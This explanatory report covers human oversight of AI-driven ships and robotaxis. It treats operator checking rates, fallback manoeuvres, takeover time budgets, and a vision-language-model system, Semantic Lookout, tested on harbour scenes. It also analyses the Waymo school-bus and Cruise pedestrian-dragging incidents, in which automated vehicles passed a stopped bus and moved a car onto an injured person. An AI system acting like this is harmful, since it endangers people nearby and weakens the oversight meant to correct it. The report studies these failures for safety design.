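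Respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but gave neutral answers on whether they could trust it. Their trust was about the same in both scenarios. In written comments, some worried about faulty sensors and false GPS signals, and others worried that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves.

The assistant always gave the correct decision, so the survey can't show whether mariners would notice a wrong one. Respondents said they rarely changed their plans after seeing its output, but most had already chosen a suitable action and had no reason to change. The four-officer study of planned manoeuvres also supplied correct vessel positions, so it can't show whether officers would notice wrong ones. The survey's question order is still worth copying, because asking operators for their own assessment first could keep the AI's answer from influencing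 what they notice, though it takes extra time.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships. The studies could cover any of several subjects, including remote operation, trust, interface design and governance, so not all of them tested transparency. The review finds that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, and it proposes displays that explain more or less depending on the operator's current state. This design is reasonable to test, but the review doesn't establish that it would help operators catch errors.

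### How many errors would an operator catch?

An invented example shows why an operator needs to recognise true statements as well as false ones. Suppose an AI sends 1,000 statements, of which 10 are wrong. The operator checks half of them, chosen at random. The checks catch 80% of the errors they cover and wrongly reject 5% of the true statements:

errors caught = 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4

true statements rejected = 990 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 25

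Six wrong statements get through, five because the operator didn't check them and one because the check failed. Of the 29 statements that the operator rejects, only 4 (about 14%) are wrong. The 5% error rate produces so many false rejections because true statements outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

Without the operator, there would have been 10 mistakes. With the operator, there are 31, because the operator accepts 6 wrong statements and rejects 25 true ones. But the mistakes aren't equally serious. Rejecting a true statement might, for example, slow the ship down unnecessarily. The operator prevents 4 mistakes and adds 25, so checking is worthwhile if accepting a wrong statement does more than 25 / 4, or about 6, times as much harm as rejecting a true one, leaving aside the operator's time. Accepting a false "no vessels ahead" could easily do far more harm than that, while accepting a wrong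 label on a distant boat may do none.

The table shows how different changes would affect the result. The new rates are also invented.

| Change | Errors caught | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25 |
| Check every statement | 8 | 50 |
| A more suspicious operator, who catches 90% but wrongly rejects 15% | 4.5 | 74 |
| Better selection, so that the checked half contains 9 of the 10 errors | 7.2 | 25 |
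| Better evidence, so that checks catch 95% and wrongly reject 1% | 4.8 | 5 |
| Better selection and better evidence | 8.6 | 5 |

When operators check more and are more suspicious, they catch more errors but also reject more true statements. Showing them better evidence next to each statement, such as a sharp, recent image or a reading from a sensor that the AI didn't use, helps them catch more errors and reject fewer true statements. They can also catch more errors with the same number of checks by choosing better which statements to check, for example by starting with those on which the sensors disagree.

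The operator can also treat a failed check as "undecided" and consult another source. Suppose this second check has the same 80% and 5% rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Of the 29 doubtful statements, it would reject about 3 of the 4 wrong ones and only about 1 of the 25 true ones. But it would clear about one error that the first check caught, so the operator may want to stay cautious where a mistake could cause a collision.

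The 80% and 5% used here don't come from any ship, so an ROC would need to measure its own operators' rates. It could do this in a simulator by inserting false statements among true ones. If the true detection rate were 80%, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points with 20 false statements and 4 points with 100. The false statements should be rare and spread over many sessions, because operators who expect an error every few minutes will probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary watch.

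## What should the ship do while the operator is still checking?

A ship keeps moving while the operator studies a radar sweep or waits for a clearer image. If the onboard AI meets something it can't handle, the ship needs a safe way to behave until a person is in control. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, divide this period into three stages:

1. Alert. The software detects that something is outside its normal experience and notifies the operator.
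2. Fallback manoeuvre. The ship makes one short, cautious movement of a kind that people approved in advance, or holds its position.
3. Override. The operator takes control, and the operator's commands take priority over the software's.

The ship performs the manoeuvre in its fallback state, which it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. The design follows a 2024 draft of the MASS Code, which called for a fallback state and for override at any time.

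Whether the sequence works depends on the takeover time, which runs from the alert to effective human control, and the time budget, which is how long the ship has before the hazard reaches it. A quick takeover can still come too late if the budget is short. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of research on cars, treats the two as separate quantities.

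### Stopping an action or releasing it

An operator's check can act as a veto, where the ship carries out its plan unless the operator stops it, or as a release, where the ship waits until the operator approves the plan.

| Operator | Veto | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The plan goes ahead, even if it is bad | The ship carries on as before, even towards a hazard |
| Wrong | The operator stops a good manoeuvre or lets a bad one through | The operator approves a bad manoeuvre or holds back a good one |
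| Cut off | The plan goes ahead, and an operator who spots a mistake can't stop it | The ship can't get approval, however urgently it needs to act |

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 urgent manoeuvres, of which 10 are bad, and the operator fails to answer one proposal in ten in time. If the operator is no more likely to miss the bad ones, a veto lets about 1 bad manoeuvre through unchecked, while a release blocks about 99 good ones. These figures are invented, but they show why a release is a poor choice for a manoeuvre that can't wait. It suits actions that the ship can safely postpone, such as returning to its route after an alert or entering a narrow channel. Christensen and colleagues divide the work the same way. The fallback manoeuvre starts without approval, but the software may not change the voyage plan.

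Under a veto, silence could mean that the operator checked the plan and found nothing wrong, or that they have not looked at it. A button for "seen, no objection" would distinguish the two cases. The ship can detect a lost link more easily, because regular signals from the shore stop arriving, and it can then follow a rule that its designers set for that case.

### How long do people need?

Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran early experiments on highly automated inland vessels. According to Christensen and colleagues, the results suggest that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

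Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in a simulator, some of them navigators and the others video gamers. Each person dealt with two critical events. The automation detected the first and handed over control, while the participant had to detect the second. The researchers varied five conditions:

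- the participant's background
- whether the participant had watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes
- whether there were one or three vessels to supervise
- whether the participant had 20 or 60 seconds to act
- whether a decision support system was available

Participants performed worse when they had three vessels, less time or no decision support. The length of the watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither navigators nor gamers outperformed the other group. The five conditions had two settings each, which made 32 combinations with an average of one participant per combination. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that three vessels are harder than one than it is for conclusions about a particular combination, such as three vessels with 20 seconds and no support.

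Captains of crewed ships report much longer times. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Like an operator who was watching another ship, a captain called to the bridge has to work out what is happening before acting. The captains said that in emergencies they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. The longest answer was 10 minutes. More experienced captains didn't report shorter times.

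For their most stressful call, the captains said they took 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available. In more ordinary recent calls, they took about as long but had 10.3 minutes. These times are from memory. They also include the walk to the bridge, so an operator already at a console should be faster.

The operator is worse off than a captain in one respect, because a captain gets a briefing from the officer on watch, while an operator taking over a crewless ship may have only messages and alarms from the equipment. The captains rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 stressful calls. They rated the messages and alarms from bridge equipment as effective in only 18, and as ineffective in 11.

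### A time budget

Suppose a ship will reach a hazard in 90 seconds. Messages to shore and back take 2 seconds in total, and the ship needs 40 seconds to turn clear once it receives a command. The table shows how much time is left with each of two takeover times.

| | Fast takeover | Slow takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contact | 90 s | 90 s |
| Link delay | −2 s | −2 s |
| Manoeuvre | −40 s | −40 s |
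| Takeover | −20 s | −60 s |
| Margin | 28 s | −12 s |

The slow operator acts 12 seconds too late. The fast operator has 28 seconds to spare, but may have taken the joystick without verifying anything. Fetching one uncompressed camera image over a 5 Mbit/s link would take 10 of those 28 seconds, and the operator would still have to look at it.

An average takeover time can hide failures. Consider operators who have 48 seconds to take over, and who take 20 seconds in nine cases out of ten and 60 seconds in the tenth. Their average is 24 seconds, which leaves an average margin of 24 seconds, but one takeover in ten would still fail. Designers should therefore plan for slow takeovers and for the time the check itself needs.

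The fallback manoeuvre can give the operator more time to check. If the hazard is a stationary object 450 m ahead and the ship is moving at 5 metres per second, halving the speed at once would double the time to contact from 90 to 180 seconds. The slow operator would then have a margin of 78 seconds. The real gain would be smaller because a heavy ship takes a while to slow down. If the ship does nothing at first, its software has to begin turning within 50 seconds of the alert, even if no one has answered.

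### When two ships call at once

An operator who oversees several ships may still be checking one ship's alert when another ship sends one. Suppose each ship raises one alert a day at a random time, and each alert occupies the operator for 10 minutes. With three ships, the chance that one of the other two raises an alert during those 10 minutes is about 2 × 10 / 1,440, or 1.4%. With ten ships, it is about 6%. These invented figures assume that the alerts are unrelated, but fog, a network failure or a fault in shared software could set off alerts on several ships together.

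The second ship may have to wait for most of the 10 minutes, so its fallback state has to stay safe for much longer than a normal takeover takes. The ROC could also assign a second operator to handle the overflow. Christensen and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions. Massterly's trial with three cargo ships began two months later and kept a bridge team on each ship.

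### Why not simply stop?

A ship can stop and wait less easily than a driverless car, which can often pull over. It has no brakes, and wind and current still move it once it has lost its speed. A 1-knot current would carry it about 310 m in 10 minutes unless it anchored or used its thrusters to hold position. Many ships also steer poorly at low speed, because a rudder needs water flowing past it.

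Slowing down can even cause a collision. In the encounter with the fishing boat in the first section, the ship was doing 5 metres per second and the boat would have passed about 200 m away. If the ship had slowed to 4.3 metres per second, they would have reached the crossing point at the same moment. Halving the speed would have raised the CPA to about 845 m. The software therefore has to calculate the effect of slowing down, as it would for any other manoeuvre.

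Other vessels also plan their movements around what a ship is doing. Under rule 17 of the COLREGs, when one vessel must keep out of the way, the other should normally hold its course and speed. A ship that stops without warning disrupts the other vessel's plan.

MUNIN, an earlier research project in which Porathe took part, proposed that a ship should stop if it loses contact with shore. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe prefers a "minimum risk condition" that depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, it might as well carry on for a while and wait for the link to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for vessels coming up on its starboard quarter (behind and to the right), leave the lane, and then anchor or hold position. Meanwhile, it would broadcast recorded radio messages and display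 the appropriate signals.

### Semantic Lookout

The right fallback manoeuvre may depend on what an object means. A planner such as SB-MPC compares distances, paths and rules. It might treat a flag on a buoy as a small obstacle and pass close by, although the flag means that divers are in the water. To handle such cases, Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout, which uses a vision-language model (VLM) to choose the fallback manoeuvre.

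A separate monitor raises the alert. About once every one or two seconds, a VLM describes the camera image in one sentence, and another model turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this list with those for 1,000 images of normal scenes:

anomaly score = 1 − highest similarity to any normal scene

The monitor raises an alert if the score exceeds 0.2375, a limit that about 95% of the normal scenes stay below. In a small test, it detected all 10 artificial anomalies, including a burning dock and floating containers, but that result is consistent with a true detection rate of only about 72%. It also raised false alarms on about 4% of normal images. At one image per second, that would mean a false alarm every 25 seconds on average, though the alarms would tend to cluster because consecutive images are similar. An operator couldn't handle that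 many, so the monitor would need a further filter.

After an alert, Semantic Lookout works in five steps:

1. A program marks which pixels in the forward camera image show water. The result is the water mask.
2. The software draws short, straight paths ahead of the boat. It discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of something that isn't water.
3. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and numbers them on the image. Number 0 means holding position.
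4. The VLM looks at the numbered image and returns one number, a confidence score, and up to 15 words each on what it sees, why that matters and what to do.
5. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot, half its normal speed, until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

The VLM can only select a path that has passed the water check or hold the boat in place, so a bad answer can't put the boat on any other course. If the VLM takes too long or returns an unusable answer, or if no path passes the check, the boat holds position and notifies the ROC.

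The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The software blends the two sets of commands:

force = (1 − α) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

When the operator moves the joystick, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. If the software pushes forward with 100 units and the operator pushes back with 100, the boat still gets 50 units forward at first. The commands cancel when α reaches one third, and the operator has full control only when it reaches 1. Because the override starts at once but takes time to finish, a time budget should include the transition.

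Control returns gradually to the software some time after joystick input stops. This protects the boat if the link fails during a takeover, but it could surprise an operator who released the joystick on purpose so the boat would drift.

### Forty harbour scenes

Christensen and colleagues tested the choice of path on 40 images from milliAmpere1, a 5-metre research boat. The images showed ten scenes each of a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but an AI image editor added the fires and signs. They tested 10 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 21 configurations. They ran each configuration on every scene three times.

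The first test measured how well the models understood the scene. Another model, GPT-5, compared each answer with a description written by people and scored it from 0 to 1. Half the score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for saying why it mattered and a quarter for proposing a sensible action.

The second test compared the software's chosen path with human judgement. The software took the majority choice of the model's three answers and held position if all three differed. At least 11 people rated each scene, marking every path they considered acceptable and the one they thought best. A path counted as accepted if at least 60% of them marked it acceptable, and up to three paths could count as best.

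| Model or fixed rule | Mean response time | Scene score | Accepted path | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 s | 0.51 | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.83 | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.1 s | 0.83 | 60% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6 s | 0.77 | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 17.2 s | 0.85 | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 30.0 s | 0.87 | 58% | 40% |
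| GPT-5, high effort | 59.2 s | 0.87 | 55% | 43% |
| Always hold position | about 0 s | – | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | about 0 s | – | 50% | 13% |

The fastest model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 0.51 for understanding the scenes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at minimal effort also answered in under 10 seconds, but they scored nearly as well as GPT-5 at high effort, which took a minute. A high score for understanding didn't guarantee a good choice of path, though. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83, but its paths did exactly as well as always holding position in each of the four kinds of scene, probably because it chose to stop almost every time.

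The best result, 68%, is uncertain. It is 27 of 40 scenes, compared with 20 for always going to starboard, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52 to 80% and 35 to 65%). It is also the highest of 21 configurations tested on the same 40 scenes, so luck may have helped, especially as GPT-5 did worse with more reasoning effort.

Performance also varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. Nearly every model recognised the fires, but the best score for understanding the diver flags was only 0.62. Models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy, and some then gave sensible-sounding advice such as "keep clear" without having identified the hazard. In the scenes with flags or a person in the water, raters accepted the path furthest to starboard in 7 out of 10, more often than they accepted any model's choice. In the sign scenes, they accepted that path only once,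 but accepted several models' choices 8 or 9 times. A fixed rule such as always taking the path furthest to starboard can therefore beat the models on one kind of hazard and fail badly on another, which is the best argument for a system that tries to understand the scene.

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated how the boat's distance from the fire would change. After a minute, the path chosen by GPT-5 at low effort had taken the boat an average of 3.5 m further away, while keeping course had taken it 4.3 m closer and going to starboard 2.9 m closer. One scene accounts for 19.5 m of the total gain of 35 m, and without it the average falls to about 1.7 m. The simulation also left out the model's response time of about 16 seconds. The direction of the result is encouraging, but ten scenes with a stationary fire can't show how much safety the system adds.

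### On the water

The researchers then ran the whole sequence five times in a harbour, with a diver flag on a blue buoy as the hazard. They triggered the alerts by hand, so the runs didn't test the monitor. GPT-5 at medium effort took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In the run they describe in detail, it recognised the flag and chose a path to the left of the buoy. The operator in the ROC then took over and brought the boat to a dock.

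Thirty seconds matters little to a boat that starts from rest, as this one did, but a cargo ship moving at 5 metres per second would travel 150 metres in that time. The software fixes the paths on the map at the moment of the alert, so the ship would by then be well past their starting points. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that answers in under 10 seconds and repeats its assessment, with a slower model as a second opinion when time allows.

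The same five runs served as a study of the display. The five participants came from within the organisation. None had steered a boat remotely before, and three had never driven one at all. The researchers asked each to imagine being in charge of ten ferries, then brought them to the console after the boat had begun its manoeuvre. All five understood the problem to some extent and took over without a collision, but they reported several difficulties:

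- They had to divide their attention between a camera screen with the AI's text and a map on another screen.
- They often missed how long ago the system had detected the hazard, although the display showed it.
- They found the text too long to read while acting.
- Several couldn't tell whether the boat was already manoeuvring or only suggesting something.

The last difficulty is serious because an operator who thinks the boat is waiting for approval may not use the veto in time. The researchers recommend keeping the control mode always visible and marking the hazard and the planned path on the camera picture. The study didn't measure takeover time, and no participant supervised more than one boat.

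Christensen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. It relies on one forward camera, and they tested it in one harbour, but not at night or in glare, rain or spray. It chooses a straight path once and doesn't replan, so the safest manoeuvre may not be among its options. The models also ran on remote servers, so the system depends on another link that can fail.

### What could an operator check?

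Semantic Lookout's answer is short enough to check piece by piece.

| Output | What the operator can check |
|---|---|
| What the model sees | Whether the object is in the camera image, at the place and of the kind described |
| Why it matters | Whether the hazard really has that meaning, for example whether the flag is a diver flag |
| What to do, in words | Whether the numbered path does the same, such as passing to the left of the buoy |
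| The path | Whether radar and the sea chart show it to be clear and deep enough |
| Hold position | Whether the model chose to stop, or the software stopped because something failed |

The operator should check the path most carefully. The water mask comes from one camera and can't show a sandbank below the surface. A radar picture or sea chart would be an independent source. The 40-pixel margin covers fewer metres close to the boat than far away. The operator should also look outside the camera's view, because the safest way out may be behind the boat.

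Agreement between the text and the path is weaker evidence, because the same model produces both in the same reply. The confidence score can't replace a check, because the tests don't show that choices with high scores tend to be good.

### When the link fails

Many interruptions are too short to justify a fallback manoeuvre. On one of the cruise ships in the Starlink measurements, the connection dropped about every two hours, usually for a second or less. The ship should wait for a set period before entering the fallback state, and that period should be shorter when a hazard is near.

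A delayed command can also become dangerous. Suppose the operator approves a turn, the link fails, and the approval arrives 30 seconds later, after another vessel has moved into the path of the turn. Each command should carry an expiry time, after which the ship ignores it.

Porathe proposes that the ROC run a copy of the ship's decision software and feed it the same data. If the link fails, the copy continues from the last known situation and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. The copy might still receive AIS messages through coastal radio stations or other vessels.

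As Porathe acknowledges, this picture soon goes out of date. If a vessel moving at 5 metres per second turns 90 degrees just after the link fails, it will be more than 400 m from its predicted position a minute later. A boat that appears after the failure will be missing from the picture unless it transmits AIS. The display should therefore mark the picture as simulated and show how long ago the last real data arrived. The copy also cannot independently check the ship's decisions, because it runs the same software on the same data and would repeat the same mistakes.

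### Helping the operator catch up

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a sudden handover can go. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who couldn't make sense of their displays. All 228 people on board died. Porathe concludes that an autonomous ship should always have a plan and already be carrying it out when it calls for help. The operator can then overrule the plan, but the ship doesn't depend on an answer.

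To help the operator decide, Porathe proposes a window that opens automatically with the alarm. It would show only the information needed for this problem, how the AI interprets the situation, and what it intends to do. A timer would count down to the deadline for a decision, next to the action the ship will take if the operator doesn't decide in time. In the time budget above, the timer would start at the 48 seconds that remain of the 90 after the link delay and the manoeuvre.

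When another vessel crosses from starboard, the display would show the AI's chosen course as a solid green line. Dashed green lines would show other courses that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines would show courses that don't. The operator could click on a different line or steer with the joystick. Porathe intends the display for decisions that the operator has one to ten minutes to make, and would leave split-second decisions to the ship.

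Porathe developed these ideas at a desk during the pandemic and didn't test them with users. Veitch and colleagues later found that people performed better with decision support, but that doesn't show that this design would work. The window opens only if the AI detects a hazard, and if the AI misjudges that hazard, the operator loses time on irrelevant information. A countdown beside a highlighted answer may also encourage people to accept that answer, and participants in the experiments on automation bias often followed wrong advice. A current camera image and radar picture in the window would at least give the operator something to compare with the AI's account.

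Porathe leaves open whether the software should be able to stop a human from making a serious mistake, such as steering onto a shoal that is clearly on the chart. In Semantic Lookout, joystick input always overrides the AI, which protects the boat from the AI's mistakes but not from the operator's. A case involving a school bus in Austin, Texas, shows that a remote human can be wrong even when the vehicle has stopped to wait for an answer.

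## What happens when the remote human gives the wrong answer?

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, as Texas law requires. It then drove past the bus after a person in Michigan answered a question wrongly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on remote assistance, in which a distant human gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that continues to drive itself.

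### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight:

1. A school bus heading west stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. The Waymo car, which was empty and heading east, was the first vehicle to stop.
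3. Three other cars passed the bus in the left westbound lane.
4. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth car passed the bus, in the right eastbound lane.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

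The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the software's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB also hasn't said whether the car would have stayed stopped if the agent had answered "Yes". Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025 over a software fault that could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, so the car might have driven on anyway.

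The NTSB had released no final finding by mid-November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report on a little-known website, said the investigation was still open. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the investigation began in January that it would likely take 12 to 14 months, so the result may come in early 2027.

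The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is now examining whether the December recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the software fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query concerns the software, and opening it doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

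### Why one wrong answer could matter so much

The prompt combined two claims, that the object was a school bus and that its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle or a school bus with its lights off, so it's hard for software to compare the answer with the camera images. The NTSB hasn't said whether the agent could also have answered "unclear".

It also hasn't said what the agent was looking at. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says agents can generally watch live video from the car's outside cameras, view a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and rewind the video. The 3D picture is fused data, so it would probably also lack a stop arm that the software had missed. Video is better evidence, but flashing lights are dark between flashes, and a passing car can briefly hide a stop arm. Rewinding the video a few seconds could solve both problems.

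A single "No" from the remote human was enough to end the car's cautious behavior. Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice is that the car's software can reject it. In Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, McNamara (2026) writes that the software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that Waymo tests this in every software release. He gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

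That safeguard works better when the agent suggests a path than when the agent answers a factual question. Sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path. In Austin, the lane past the bus may well have been empty, and the danger was that a child might step into it. The software had also asked because it was uncertain about the signals, so it may have had little evidence to check the answer against.

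Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that an agent who supplies such a fact is doing part of the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he gives the colour of a traffic light as an example, and says a wrong answer of that kind was involved in an earlier Waymo mishap. Waymo describes an agent's information as one additional input, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. The Austin case supports him on this point, since the software controlled the steering and brakes throughout and the car still passed the bus.

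### How sure should the software be before it moves?

Let p be the probability, after the agent's answer, that the bus's signals are on. Driving on makes sense only if:

p × (harm of passing an active bus) < (1 − p) × (cost of waiting for nothing)

If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, p has to be below about 0.1%. The table shows how agents' answers would change p if they answered "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and 98% of vehicles without them.

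| Software's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |

All these figures are invented, but they show that one answer from an agent who is right 98% of the time may not be enough to release the car. Two independent answers are enough if the software initially rated the signals as equally likely to be on or off, but not if it gave a 90% probability that they were on. In that case the car should stay where it is until there is new evidence, such as the stop arms folding in.

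### Possible remedies and what they cost

A second agent adds little if both agents look at the same picture, so the second should see footage from a different camera or a later time, and shouldn't see the first agent's reply. Waymo could limit the extra work by asking for a second opinion only when an answer would release the car from a cautious state, since a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait.

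More checks also mean longer queues. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at about 70 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If requests arrive at random and one agent handles them, a common model gives:

average wait = handling time × b / (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the agent is busy. If b is 40% and a request takes 10 seconds, the average wait is about 7 seconds. Doubling the number of requests raises b to 80% and the wait to 40 seconds. A pool of 70 agents would have much shorter waits at the same load, but they would also rise steeply once nearly everyone was busy.

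Something similar may have happened during a power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo's cars sometimes requested a confirmation check at dark traffic lights. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, warned that delays can escalate when there are more requests than remote assistance can handle. Some stationary robotaxis also blocked others.

Showing evidence with the question would be cheaper. The software could send a few seconds of video of the bus's lights and side, ask about the vehicle and its signals separately, and offer "can't tell" as an answer. It could also require the agent to mark the folded stop arm on the image before the car moves. This would make a careless "No" less likely, though it would add a few seconds to each request and wouldn't help if the video missed the arm.

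The strictest remedy is a rule that the car may not proceed while its own sensors contradict the agent's answer. An agent could then make the car more cautious but not less. However, a false detection, such as a poster of a stop sign on a parked bus, could leave the car stuck in traffic. It would then need another way to get permission to proceed, perhaps from a senior agent who had seen the conflicting images. It's unclear whether this rule would have stopped the car in Austin, because the NTSB hasn't published what the car's software had detected.

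Several of Waymo's existing safeguards focus on the individual agent. McNamara says that agents must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months, and that a mistake leads to instant decertification and remedial training. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, and measuring handling time could encourage agents to rush. If a badly worded question contributed to the mistake, removing the agent also leaves that question in place for the next one. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, describes a broader approach. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says the company investigates how an error arose and may change its tools or processes as a result.

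Outside auditors had examined Waymo's programme before the Austin error. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the certification company TÜV SÜD had spent several days observing operations and confirmed that they followed the industry's best practice. An audit of training and procedures can be accurate without estimating how often agents answer wrongly.

### The Cruise collision: no time to correct the machine

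In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM), made its own mistake and moved before a person could correct it. Most public information about the causes comes from reports that Cruise commissioned. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and Koopman (2024) notes that Exponent's part is redacted.

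Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked slightly, struck her and ran over her with its left wheel before it stopped. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian 6 metres*, citing Exponent's analysis, reports that it could have stayed there. But the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h.

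The car had evidence of the error on board. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

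The car would have covered 6 metres in 1.7 seconds at a constant 12.4 km/h, or in about 3.5 seconds if it accelerated steadily from rest to that speed. A remote agent would have had to see the pedestrian, understand where she was and send a command within that time. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars* quotes interview notes in which one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

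Pulling over was the car's fallback manoeuvre, and here it caused further harm. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023 because, as it told NHTSA, a car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The software didn't wait for an answer, so a second reviewer or a better-worded question wouldn't have helped. It needed to check the area under and around the car before moving, and to stay still if the result was unclear.

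### What the Senate inquiry found

The inquiry of 2026 was the work of one senator's office, not of a Senate committee. Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies in February with 14 questions about remote assistance. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reported the results on 31 March:

- All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help.
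- Waymo was the only one with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines.
- Those agents need a local driving licence, not a US one.
- Typical one-way delays between vehicle and agent ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.
- Every company gave assurances that its software would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin case calls into question.

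The last finding is the most important for remote checking. The incident shows that a general promise to reject bad advice isn't enough, although one incident can't show how often software fails to catch a wrong answer. Markey had also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident but withheld its incident logs as confidential business information, so outsiders can't work out an error rate.

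The report is less convincing when it suggests that a foreign licence or a slow connection may have contributed to the error in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, the car was standing still, and Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. A median doesn't rule out a bad connection that morning, but it seems at least as likely that the agent misread the picture or the question.

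Waymo says its agents give advice and don't drive. McNamara writes that they don't continuously watch any vehicle, that they usually spend only seconds on a request, and that the software resolves most requests before an agent replies. Waymo told CBS News it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers do. Settling the question would require data on how many stopped buses the cars and human drivers each encounter.

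Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His office (2026) said he was preparing legislation on agents' location and qualifications, as well as on delays and reporting.

### Which lessons carry over to ships?

The fishing boat from the earlier encounter raises the same problem as the school bus. Suppose the ship's software is keeping well clear and asks the operator, "Is this a fishing boat with its gear out?" A mistaken "No" could lead the software to disregard the ship's duty to keep clear under rule 18. The software would do better to ask about the boat and the gear separately, send a zoomed image with the question, and accept "can't tell" as an answer. The ship should keep clear until the evidence for "No" is strong, since an unnecessary detour usually does little harm.

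A ship in open water often has more time than a car for a second operator to check. The fishing boat was about nine minutes from its closest point of approach, so a second operator could spend a minute on a different sensor. Near a quay or in a narrow channel, there may be too little time, as there was in San Francisco. If a ship may have hit a small boat, its software shouldn't classify the impact as driftwood and return to the route before somebody has looked for people in the water.

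A ship can't stop and wait for an answer as easily as the Waymo did, so while it waits, its software has to follow a course that is safe whichever answer is right. If no such course exists, the software has to ask early enough for people to check the reply.

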